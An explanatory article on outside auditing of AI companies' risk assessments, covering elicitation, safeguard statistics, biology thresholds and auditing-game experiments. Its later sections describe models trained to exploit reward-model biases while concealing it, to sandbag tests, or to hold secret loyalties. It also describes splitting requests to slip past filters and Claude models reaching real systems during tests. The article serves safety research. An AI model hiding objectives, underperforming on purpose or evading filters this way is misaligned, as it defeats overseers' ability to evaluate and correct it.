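# External technical auditing of AI companies' risk assessments

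## What outside experts examine in an AI company's risk assessment

In external technical auditing of AI, people outside a company check its claims about the dangers of its own AI systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use. It usually does its own risk assessment, in which it judges what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is and whether its precautions are enough. The provider sets out this assessment and the evidence for it in a risk report. External assessors, who may come from a nonprofit testing group, an auditing firm or a government institute, then examine the system, the report or the company itself.

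External auditing of AI companies' risk assessments resembles financial auditing and product testing but is much newer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable general-purpose systems as of December 2025. It found that most outside assessors had only the access ordinary users have, and that providers took part voluntarily.

### The parts of a risk assessment

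A risk assessment is an argument in which each step depends on the one before. The provider first describes how harm could occur, including who would do what with the system and who would be hurt. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said stronger precautions must be in place, and uses test results to show whether the system has reached it. The provider then describes its safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access, and draws a conclusion about the remaining risk.

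Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in February 2026. The report applies this pattern to four catastrophic dangers. One is sabotage. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily for coding, so a model with bad aims, or one that made mistakes, could undermine the company's safety research. The evidence is largely tests for hidden goals and skill at deception, and the safeguards are monitoring and security controls. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it concludes that the risk is low, with substantial uncertainty.

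The thresholds are in a separate document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For automated research, the test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic also commits in the policy to explaining whether the benefits of its work justify the risks, so the final step is partly a value judgement. Anthropic distinguishes the risk that its systems add to what other providers' systems already pose from the risk the world would face if every provider behaved as it does. An assessor has to know which of these a "low" rating describes.

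A hypothetical case shows how the argument can fail. A provider called Larch assesses whether its chatbot could help an unskilled person hack the controls of a small town's waterworks. The threshold is met if the chatbot can guide such a person through the whole attack. The chatbot completes four of fifty practice attacks, and a filter stops 98 of 100 forbidden requests. Larch concludes that the risk is low.

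The route to harm may be incomplete. Larch considered the public but overlooked the temporary workers who rate the chatbot's answers, using a version without the filter. The threshold may be too generous, since a chatbot stays below it even if it does nine tenths of the work and leaves one step that any hobbyist could look up. The test may be weak if Larch's testers gave the chatbot one attempt and no tools, because a patient user with twenty attempts and a place to run code will do better. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

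The filter's score also makes it look more effective than it is. If every forbidden request has an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tries a hundred times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Finally, Larch may treat the chatbot's weakness and the filter's strength as two separate protections, even though a user can defeat both by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking questions, which get better answers and never trigger the filter.

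From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on its models, according to the company's August risk report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report had not considered those platforms, and the company has since corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low". It also changed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous people to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, a change that anyone comparing only the two reports' conclusions would miss. Anthropic concedes that its models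 may significantly help such dangerous people but holds that they do not meet the new threshold.

The worry about tests has some experimental support. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes experiments by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

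### Why a provider's own word is not enough

The usual complaint about companies assessing their own risks is conflict of interest. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, who said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues write that safety staff may have to narrow the scope of their work, or sign off early, to meet a launch date. Even without that pressure, they add, colleagues who share assumptions also share blind spots. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning from another industry, because regulators had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

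Providers can also fail to notice incidents involving their own models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests. According to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began looking two days after its competitor OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office inferred that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents. That inference comes from a critic and can't be proved, but the dates are consistent with it. Anthropic did publish both these incidents and the filter gap, and The Next Web knew of no rival that had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards.

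Publishing a risk assessment does not let everyone check its reasoning, because much of the evidence has to stay confidential to avoid helping attackers or competitors, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. The February report runs to more than a hundred pages, and its table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted, meaning that the company removed the material before publication. The more basic limit is that a published assessment covers only what the provider thought of. Even an expert reading the report in February could not have learned from it that the feedback platforms lacked filters, because the report did not mention them.

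### What outsiders can check

In the narrowest kind of examination, an evaluator gives a model tasks and measures what it can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues credit tests by the British and American government institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. Such a test checks one step in the risk assessment's argument, but provides little evidence about whether the provider chose the right route to harm to analyze.

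Reviewing a risk report means checking its whole argument, ideally with the confidential passages restored. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, did this for one chapter of Anthropic's February report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That judgment does not settle whether the conclusion is true.

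An auditor in the strict sense gives an opinion on whether an organisation meets stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. Anthropic commits in its policy to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy excludes substantive outcomes from this review, so the company could pass even if its view of the danger was wrong. A broader audit is difficult because nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria.

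Incident investigators look for the causes of something that went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that after the July disclosures, the company began its own analysis and planned an independent review with METR. The preliminary account involves several causes. An outside testing environment had an open internet connection by mistake, the models' instructions said they had no internet access, and the models may have explained away signs that the systems they encountered were real. To separate these causes, an investigator needs the records of those runs, which a fresh test of the model would not supply.

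### Who does the checking, and what makes them independent

Every AI company checks its own work to some degree. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether it is adequate. All of them work for the company and can see nearly everything.

A contractor is an outsider whom the provider hires for a defined job, such as spending two weeks trying to break a filter. The provider sets the question and may keep the findings private. An independent third party chooses its own methods, reaches its own conclusions and can publish them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives several reasons for bringing in third parties, including added expertise and independence of method. A contractor can supply the expertise without being independent. The same organisation may be a contractor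 on one project and an independent assessor on another, depending on what it signed. Most of these contracts are confidential, and some providers do not name the evaluators they use, which can make it hard for outsiders to tell which role an evaluator played.

Financial ties are the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company and audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often limit the share of a firm's yearly fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay under such a limit, because there are so few possible clients. They also want auditors' pay not to depend on the result, but they admit that an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. They say the auditors at Enron and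 Wirecard failed while getting most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Anthropic selects its own reviewers, in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in overseeing the company. Its choice is subject to serious conditions, since the reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic has committed to a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for an outside reader to judge its conclusion. The Trust can now also demand an outside audit, but it had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

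The last condition is freedom to publish. Anthropic's reviewers must keep confidential material secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct. People disagree about who should decide what counts as confidential. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has promised not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to arbitration, so that the company, which has a stake in the outcome, would not make the decision.

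### What the assessor gets to see

An assessor's independence is of little use without access to the evidence. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, argues that any audit needs at least this access because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. With white-box access, the assessor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity, and can retrain the model to look for dormant abilities.

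*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what auditors can miss with only black-box access. When Larch's chatbot declines to help with the waterworks, a black-box tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. The difference matters because someone may later switch the filter off. A provider that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

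Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It gives a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it picks its words. Access to documents, logs and staff is a separate kind that neither black-box nor white-box access includes. Casper and colleagues call a broad version of it "outside-the-box" access, since it concerns how a company built and deployed a system, not the model's inner workings. Anthropic's filter gap shows both its value and its limits. Testers of the public product would have found the filters working, and examining the model's weights would have revealed nothing. The ordinary logs would not have helped either, because the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging. An assessor would have had to read raw transcripts or talk to someone who knew about the setting. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician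 who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Researchers have since begun running experiments to measure how much different kinds of access add.

### What international standards ask

International standards give providers a common procedure for managing risk but leave outside review largely optional. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual stages as planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks, with monitoring and review throughout. ISO 31000, the general standard, is guidance that an organisation can follow using its own reviewers. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, requires impartial internal audits, and a company may also seek certification of its management system from an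 outside body. Neither standard requires a provider to let an outsider test a particular model or read an unredacted risk report.

Most of the AI standards also predate general-purpose systems, whose uses a provider cannot list in advance. Governments have started to write guidance for outside evaluators. One example is the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

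### The people who bear the effects

ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The second definition covers everyone affected by a system, whether or not they use it or have a contract with its provider.

Four rights of affected people come up most often. An applicant whom hiring software ranks low because of her sex or ethnic origin has a claim to non-discrimination. Someone whose face appears in a sexual image that a stranger made with an AI tool has a claim to privacy. The right to fair procedure means that a person can learn the reasons for a decision and contest it. Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union who are harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation, which may in turn entitle them to a remedy. They argue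 that black-box methods often produce unreliable explanations, so the assessor's access can affect whether this right is of any use. The residents of the town that drinks the water have a claim to safety.

These people are rarely the auditor's client. The rejected applicant dealt with an employer, which may have bought the software from a vendor, which may have built it on a provider's model. She is not a party to any of those contracts. The person in the fake image has signed no contract and may not know which system produced it. Neither can give an auditor access to the system or afford an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and estimate that even the lightest would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Under their plan, the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, receive the full findings, while the public gets a summary.

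The scope of the provider's own assessment can also exclude the people affected by a system's decisions. Anthropic's risk reports cover only catastrophic dangers, and the company deals with other harms elsewhere, so even a flawless review of such a report would not explain why an applicant was turned down. A system may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination, which measures averages, and still reason in a biased way about an individual. Outside experts will examine the applicant's case only if a legislature, a regulator or a court requires it, or if researchers test the product without the provider's invitation.

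## Testing a claim about biological misuse

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it said the model gave "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. Checking a claim like this takes many kinds of knowledge. Anthropic no longer relies on this claim for its strongest models. It accepts that they may be able to help a novice and argues that its safeguards keep the risk low. An assessor therefore has to find out how much a model could help and then how well the safeguards work.

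Nobody can test the claim directly, since that would mean asking novices to make weapons. All the evidence comes from substitutes such as exams, rehearsed plans, computer tasks and safer laboratory work. An assessor has to know how closely each one resembles making a weapon. The provider should also say beforehand how much help would count as material. Otherwise it can set the threshold above the results after seeing them.

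### Question-and-answer tests

The easiest evidence to gather is a model's score on an exam. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks such scores, describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which the major AI companies all use. Each question presents a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers the model's abilities and safeguards, reports a score of 0.58. Human experts averaged 0.221.

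A written virology exam is most informative when a model fails it, because a model that knows little virology can't teach a novice much. A high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's knowledge. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The exam also doesn't measure hands-on laboratory skill.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried thoroughly to draw out what the model can do, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the scores on several of its biology tests, so for some of them it used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the usual safeguards but still occasionally refused.

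Test settings also affect the scores. Anthropic recently updated the virology exam so that newer models could reason at greater length before answering. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and an assessor likewise should not accept a gap of that size as a provider's evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the last.

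### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people act as attackers. Specialists in biology and chemistry red-teamed Mythos 5.1 by working with it on catastrophic scenarios, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

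This method covers planning and logistics, which an exam leaves out. But nobody carries out the plans, so their feasibility is also a matter of opinion, and few people are asked. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's published evidence, points out that the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts. The reviewers agreed with the company's conclusion about the model but thought it rested too heavily on the judgements of so few people.

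Experts' ratings are also an unreliable guide to how much a novice would gain from a model. Experts get more out of a model because they ask better questions and correct its mistakes. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Experts' ratings may therefore overstate what a novice would gain. But they may also understate it, because an expert may give a low rating to information that she already has and a novice lacks. The ratings alone don't show which error is larger.

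Elicitation in these tests depends on who is using the model. A distinguished virologist who seldom uses AI may get less from a model than a patient amateur who uses it every day. In an exercise with Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, Anthropic tried to address this by pairing five biologists with specialists in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but this was their own estimate, and no group attempted the task without the model.

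### Agent tasks

Models can also work as agents, which use tools and carry out many steps with little human help. Anthropic gives its models two long virology tasks, which, unlike separate exam questions, test whether a model can stay coherent over a long piece of work. It treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

Automated biology tests take place on a computer, and their scores depend on the marking scheme. Anthropic plans to retire another of its automated biology tests because a good score may not mean that the model's designs would work. The marking scheme can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would fail in a laboratory. An assessor who sees only the final percentage would miss these errors. Finding them takes someone who knows enough biology to read the model's answers and challenge the marking scheme.

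Weak elicitation in an agent task is often due to too small a budget. In a design task that Anthropic uses to study more advanced abilities, people had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The outside reviewers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources, since a million tokens cost about $50 and such specialists earn $150 to $250 an hour. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it reflects the size of the budget as much as the model's ability.

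The number of attempts has a similar effect. In the waterworks case, the chatbot from Larch, the hypothetical provider, completed four of fifty practice attacks, or 8%. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.92<sup>20</sup>, or about 81%. Repetition helps less in biology, where a failed attempt can waste weeks and the user may not know why it failed. An assessor therefore needs to know which parts of the work a person can check quickly at a desk.

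### A controlled trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence comes from giving the model to some people and withholding it from others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and try five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

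The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The staff who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not switch to a more favorable one later.

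That outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Some of the secondary results favoured the models. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without them. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of that group completed 21 of them.

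The trial also had elicitation problems. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, and many struggled to get accurate answers on a task that required detailed analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better training for participants might have improved the results, although those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

### What the null result leaves open

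The interval is wide enough to include both a doubling and a halving of the success rate, so the trial does not prove that AI is no help to novices with this kind of work.

The main reason is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but there were only nine successes in total. They calculated that a trial of this size would have detected a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

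The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model, which gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This does not demonstrate a benefit, because the range includes 1, meaning no effect, and the researchers added the analysis afterwards.

 It does count against a very large effect, at least for the models and the people in this trial.

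The other limit is that participants used models from mid-2025, and providers have released several stronger generations since. *Section 2*, a web summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports the company's own trials, which counted critical failures in written laboratory plans. The average was 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete plan, and writing one is much easier than carrying it out. But the newest of those models did best, so an assessor can't assume that the 2025 result still holds. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

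The conditions were also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped, the materials were in stock and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. An assessor should also consider that the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

### Testing the safeguards

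If a provider concedes that its model might help a novice, its case for safety depends on its safeguards. Suppose testers send 300 forbidden requests and the filter blocks every one. If the filter's true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of blocking all 300 is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

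The rule of three is a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. At a failure rate of 1%, 100,000 of 10 million comparable requests would get through. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

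Even these figures understate the risk, because real attackers don't make independent attempts. They learn from each refusal and change the next request. When they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it, so one success may lead to thousands. Testers' results aren't independent either when many of their requests are versions of the same few ideas. If their 300 requests are thirty variations on each of ten attacks, and the variations of an attack succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

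A better test gives skilled people time, feedback and a reason to keep trying, and records how long they take to get past the safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, judged that getting past that OpenAI model's safeguards was not trivial but that people who cared enough would succeed. The percentage of requests blocked is a poor measure of how well safeguards hold up against such people. Anthropic has other defences that respond to them, including rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses and a process for dealing quickly with new weaknesses. An assessor would have to test these defences separately.

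The result also applies only to the version that the testers attacked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% after launch because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. Fable 5 still refused work in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may have reduced safety only slightly, but nobody could know that from a test of the original filter.

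### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and then use it.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns well-resourced teams developing new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle, so that a team could complete the whole project without recruiting one.

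When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has reached the lower threshold, CB-1, it treats the model as having done so. It took the same approach in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of that threshold and released it with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for the model. For CB-2, Anthropic makes a judgement and may decide that an uncertain case falls short. It decided this for Claude Mythos 5, while admitting that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

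In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic made the CB-2 threshold strictly harder to reach when it changed the wording from help to substitution, and that the company was wrong to call this a clarification in that model's system card. Anthropic later listed CB-2 as an updated threshold in its August risk report, which supports his second objection.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2, including a shortage of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biology safeguards it had already applied to the Fable models.

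Two months later Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply to use Mythos.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described the model's failures of judgement as "subtle yet pervasive".

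Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted the method. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic decides whether the improvement is enough without having said what result would change its mind. He expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His worry is reasonable because the tests measure what people can do with a model now, and someone could find a better way to use it after its release.

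*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a partial remedy. Companies would set warning levels between the two thresholds and commit in advance to what each would trigger. This would still require judgement, but a company would have less room to explain away an inconvenient result. Outsiders could also see more easily when a company had changed its own standard, though the warning levels wouldn't predict a sudden jump.

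### The expertise a full check requires

Virologists are essential to a check of this kind, but they can answer only some of the questions.

| What the assessor has to find out | Who can help |
|---|---|
| Who might attempt an attack, and what stops them now | Biosecurity and intelligence specialists |
| Whether the test tasks resemble the real work | Virologists with recent laboratory experience |
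| Whether the model showed its full ability, or held back because it recognised a test | Engineers skilled in elicitation |
| Whether the questions and marking measure the right thing | Specialists in test design |
| Whether people do better with the model than without it | Trial designers, ethics reviewers and laboratory safety staff |
| What the results can and can't rule out | Statisticians |
| Whether a persistent attacker can defeat the safeguards | Security researchers |
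| Which products and versions the safeguards cover | Software engineers who know the provider's systems |
| How much added risk is acceptable | Risk analysts and public officials |

Hong and colleagues needed several kinds of experts for a single trial. An ethics board approved it, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and advisers in virology, biosecurity and national security considered whether the results were safe to publish.

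Outside specialists already supply some of the evidence that providers use. Frontier Design and METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evidence wanted outsiders to check the conclusion as well, and found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone to do so for biology. As a minimum, they proposed giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions. They say SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had both when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

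## Experiments on how much access auditors need

Researchers use auditing games to study how much an auditor's access matters. One group trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Because the first group knows the flaw, researchers can tell when an audit has missed it.

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, an AI system that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of helping its users. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this.

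*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, while others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. They held back the other five to test whether it had learned the general aim or only 47 separate habits.

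Four teams then looked for the model's problem and its cause. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and prompting the model in unusual ways. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not find the objective.

This result fits the view that auditors need deep access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, it would be the restricted team a quarter of the time. The teams also had different members, so the restricted team may have been less skilled at this kind of search. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The game does show that experts can find a deliberately concealed objective.

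### Replaying the game with AI agents

AI agents can replay the same game from scratch, whereas people know the answer after their first attempt. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with broad access found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to keep pursuing its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

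Two kinds of tool were essential to winning. One searched the training data by meaning, and the other, a sparse autoencoder, broke the model's internal activity into recurring patterns that people can label. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder helped only when it had been trained on data that included the invented documents, so it may have been largely an indirect way of searching the data.

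Researchers tried a different tool, which describes the model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. One AI system writes the description and a second tries to reconstruct the original activity from it, so the description has to preserve information. Agents with this tool could identify the root cause without any training data. The tool also produces false claims, so auditors look for claims that recur and confirm them by other means. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such tools are now common in pre-release audits.

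More data did not always help, as agents that could search only the early training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem had arisen late in training and mostly searched the later data, but the invented documents were in the early data.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. In the original experiment, two unusual prompting methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, so an auditor without the weights had some chance of finding clues. Both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model. One pattern in the rebuilt model's internal activity appeared when it exploited a bias, but nobody ran a new game to test whether auditors could use it.

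### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A method that works on one planted objective may fail on another. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

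| What the agent had | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from an automated tester called Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts many texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
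| Chat, plus a tool that alters internal activity to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose concealment training was more effective, agents did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

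These figures measure the agent's skill as well as the value of the access. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered the agent text completion without a helper, the agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. The honesty tool often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger agent or a human expert might get more out of the white-box tools. The best black-box methods also need more access than a public chat window gives, because the provider has to let the auditor bypass the usual conversation format.

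Retraining a model is another way to bring out hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method succeeded on all seven AuditBench models tested. But the researchers had screened 13 models and excluded six that did not show their supposed behaviour clearly enough, so this result isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

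### Models that hide their abilities or loyalties

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. Another team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two, using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity. It correctly identified one sandbagger but missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

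The same team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. Part of the small improvement may have come from the extra time.

Retraining was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training as a precaution, because it gives a better measure of a model's ability whether or not the model was sandbagging. They warn that a model that started sandbagging on its own might be harder to retrain.

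*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied models that secretly favoured one politician in rare circumstances. A fixed set of black-box tests detected nothing until the researchers told the auditors which politician the models favoured. Even then, no test succeeded more than 17% of the time.

The loyalty was easier to detect from the training data than by talking to the finished model, because an auditor reading the data only has to recognise an odd conversation and doesn't have to guess the rare circumstances in which it appears. An AI monitor read 100 randomly chosen conversations from the data and could pick out planted examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the total, although it was less precise at that level. At that rate, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.96875<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one planted example.

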